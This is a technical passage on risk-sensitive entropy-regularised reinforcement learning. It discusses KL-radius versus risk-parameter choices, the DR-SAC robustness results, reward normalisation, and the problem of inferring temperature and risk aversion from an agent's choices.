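| Values of the next states | β implied by δ = 0.1 | Penalty at δ = 0.1 | Penalty at β = −0.47 |
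|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0 | −4.7 | 0.044 | 0.002 |
| 2 or 0 | −0.47 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 20 or 0 | −0.047 | 4.4 | 8.5 |

With a fixed radius δ, the penalty grows in proportion to the stakes, and for small δ it is about √(2δ) times the standard deviation of the next value. With a fixed β, the agent almost ignores the risk in small gambles and values large ones near their worst outcome. A fixed radius therefore suits a designer who distrusts the model's probabilities by the same amount everywhere, and a fixed β suits one who cares mainly about large losses.

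Cui and colleagues include the entropy bonus, averaged over actions, in the values V(s′), so their backup has the two-step form and the Gibbs policy improves it without approximation. They prove that alternating between evaluation and improvement converges to the best robust policy when the number of actions is finite.

In practice, the algorithm trains on a fixed dataset. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate samples resembling its training data, produces several possible next states for each transition, which reduces the bias from using a single one. Another network outputs 1/|β| for every state and action. On the pendulum task, training with this network took 4.7 minutes, compared with 260 minutes when the algorithm solved for each β separately and 1.7 minutes for ordinary soft actor-critic.

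### How well the radius worked

Cui and colleagues tested five simulated control tasks with altered physics, noisy observations or random actions.

| Task | Radius | One of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.5 | 35% better than soft actor-critic after a 20% change in length |
| Cartpole | 0.75 | best method when fewer than half of the actions are random |
| LunarLander | 0.25 | reward of 240 after a 20% change in engine power; all other methods below 180 |
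| Reacher | 0.2 | best method at every tested level of observation noise |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | above 6,300 with joint damping changed by up to 50%; soft actor-critic falls below 5,950 |

Their headline result is a reward 9.8 times that of soft actor-critic, on LunarLander with engine power reduced by 30%. Scores on that task can be close to zero or negative, so a ratio is a poor measure of the size of the improvement. The gain on HalfCheetah is about 6%.

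The DR-SAC paper chose the radius for each task by trying three to ten values and keeping the most robust one. It doesn't describe a separate set of disturbances for this search, so the reported results may be somewhat optimistic. Where the paper reports the radius for its main robust competitor, that method also had to use the value that was best for DR-SAC.

Pendulum and HalfCheetah have deterministic transitions, so with an exact model the radius δ would not affect the policy. The agent becomes cautious only because the autoencoder generates a spread of next states where the simulator produces only one state. The effect of δ = 0.5 therefore depends on how wide that spread is, which makes δ hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues found that results on the pendulum stayed good for autoencoders with 5 to 20 latent dimensions, but a designer can't reuse a radius with a different generative model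 without testing it.

A radius δ is easier to interpret when it only has to account for limited data. After N observations of an event with two outcomes, the true probabilities lie within about 1.9/N nats of the observed frequencies, with 95% confidence, so 100 observations would give a δ of 0.019. The implied |β| shrinks roughly as 1/√N, in line with Jia's rough finding that the best β moves towards zero as data accumulate. A radius of 0.5 would correspond to only about four observations, so radii of that size are better understood as protection against a changed environment.

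### Reward units and schedules

Limits in nats have the advantage that they don't depend on the units of reward, because τ and β adjust automatically.

Designers who set τ and β directly often normalise the rewards, but this can unintentionally change the effective values of both parameters during training. In the delivery grid, the divisor is the standard deviation of recent rewards. For an agent that moves at every step, this is about 1.5 if it delivers an item every 100 steps and 4.5 if it delivers one every 10 steps. As the agent improves from the first rate to the second, a fixed β = −2 goes from the equivalent of −1.3 to −0.44 in the original units, and a fixed τ = 0.2 goes from 0.3 to 0.9. β = −2 therefore can't be copied to a program that uses raw rewards.

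Enders and colleagues also schedule the temperature τ explicitly. They tune it to between 0.1 and 0.3 for exploration early in training, then set it to zero so that the final policy doesn't sacrifice reward to stay random. Jia's bound for an investor who trades with the random policy likewise requires the temperature to fall over time.

However, exploration and robustness need different temperature schedules. The agents that reached 60% of the achievable gain kept a positive temperature to the end, which made them do worse on the training distribution. With a constant target entropy, the temperature can't stay at zero, because the rule raises τ again whenever the policy's entropy falls below the target.

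### A normalised risk parameter

For β, *Beyond Expectation* proposes a rule based on the returns of a risk-neutral policy. The designer first trains such a policy and estimates the mean μ and variance σ² of its return, then picks a preference w between −1 and 1 and sets

β = w|μ|/σ²

Since the risk adjustment is approximately βσ²/2, it equals w|μ|/2. When this approximation holds, setting w = −1 makes the agent give up about half of the average return to avoid risk. In the choice between a sure 1 and the gamble on 2.4, w = −1 gives β = −0.83 if μ and σ² are the gamble's mean and variance. The agent prefers the safe action once w falls below about −0.34.

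The rule adapts to the units of reward, but it also changes β when a constant is added to every return, even though exponential utility ranks gambles the same way with or without the constant. Suppose returns have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so that w = −0.5 gives β = −0.125. Adding 900 to every return raises the mean to 1,000 and makes β ten times as large. If the mean is zero, the rule gives β = 0 for every w. A designer could avoid both problems by replacing |μ| with the amount of average return that the agent should be willing to give up.

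The rule also relies on the mean-variance approximation, so *Beyond Expectation* recommends estimating the next two terms of the expansion to see how large they are. It also proves two bounds in terms of the range D of possible returns. The certainty equivalent is within |β|D²/8 of the mean, and the terms beyond the variance add up to at most half of the variance term if

|β| ≤ 12σ²/D³

For the gamble, with D = 2.4, this allows |β| up to 1.25. The bounds become very strict over long horizons. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can range from 0 to 100, and guaranteeing that the certainty equivalent stays within 1 of the mean requires |β| ≤ 0.0008.

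One can also try several values and compare them on held-out data. *Beyond Expectation* did this for its stock portfolio with seven values of β between −0.1 and 0.1. All three negative values made money in the test period of 2021–2023, while β = 0 and the positive values lost between 50% and 90%. The validation results gave little indication of these losses. Their ranking by Sharpe ratio correctly put β = −0.01 first, but it put β = 0 second, and that agent lost 90% in the test period.

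Some of the printed figures also conflict. At β = −0.1, the portfolio reportedly gained 46% with a Sharpe ratio of −0.86. With a risk-free rate of zero, a negative ratio means the average return was negative, and such returns can't compound to a gain.

### Estimating the parameters from choices

An observer who knows the rewards can try to infer τ and β from an agent's actions. In a linear system with quadratic costs, the mean and variance of the actions are enough to determine both. Inferring them from choices between gambles is harder.

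Economists often assume that the probability of choosing an option depends on differences in expected utility, divided by a noise parameter. Apesteguia and Ballester showed why this mixes the effects of noise and risk aversion. Greater risk aversion flattens the utility function, which can shrink these differences. With the utility function (exp(βx) − 1)/β at β = −10, a sure 1 has a utility of 0.10 and the gamble on 2.4 has a utility of 0.05. Because the difference is so small, the model predicts an almost random choice, even though the agent has a strong preference.

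Certainty equivalents might avoid this because they stay in units of reward. The table shows how often the agent takes the gamble on 2.4 at a noise level of 0.5 with a uniform reference. The milder gamble pays 1.2 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise.

| What the agent compares | β = 0 | β = −1 | β = −4 | β = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utilities, against a sure 1 | 60% | 41% | 44% | 48% |
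| Certainty equivalents, against a sure 1 | 60% | 31% | 16% | 13% |
| Certainty equivalents, against the milder gamble | 56% | 32% | 32% | 42% |

Certainty equivalents solve the problem when one option is a sure payment. The value of the sure payment stays fixed while the value of the gamble falls as risk aversion increases, so the agent gambles less often. The reversal described earlier remains when both options are gambles. An observer who sees the agent take the riskier gamble 32% of the time can't tell β = −1 from β = −4, even if τ is known. If the alternative is instead a sure payment of 1, the observer can tell them apart, because the agent gambles 31% of the time at β = −1 and 16% at β = −4.

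Varying the sure payment also reveals τ. Suppose the agent takes the gamble 31% of the time against a sure 1 and 55% of the time against a sure 0.5. Lowering the sure payment by 0.5 raised the log-odds of gambling by 1.0, from −0.80 to 0.20, so τ is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. The certainty equivalent of the gamble is then 1 − 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60, which corresponds to β ≈ −1. Estimating β precisely takes a lot of data. Even if τ is already known, 100 choices against a sure 1 leave a standard error of about 0.27 in β.

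This method assumes a uniform reference policy. If a risk-neutral agent's reference policy instead takes the safe action 70% of the time, then at τ = 0.5 the agent gambles 39% of the time against a sure 1, and the observer would wrongly infer β ≈ −0.64. Changing the sure payment doesn't expose the error, because the agent's habit shifts the log-odds by the same amount each time. To detect the habit, the observer would have to replace the gamble with a sure payment as well. If the agent still favours its usual action when both pay the same, the cause is habit rather than risk aversion.

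Apesteguia and Ballester recommend a different model, in which the risk parameter varies randomly from one choice to the next and the agent always takes the option it values most. This removes the reversal in the last row of the table, because the preference between the two gambles changes only once as β falls. But this agent never chooses a sure 0.9 over a sure 1, which an agent with the Gibbs policy does 45% of the time at τ = 0.5. The model therefore can't describe an agent that explores by trying inferior actions.
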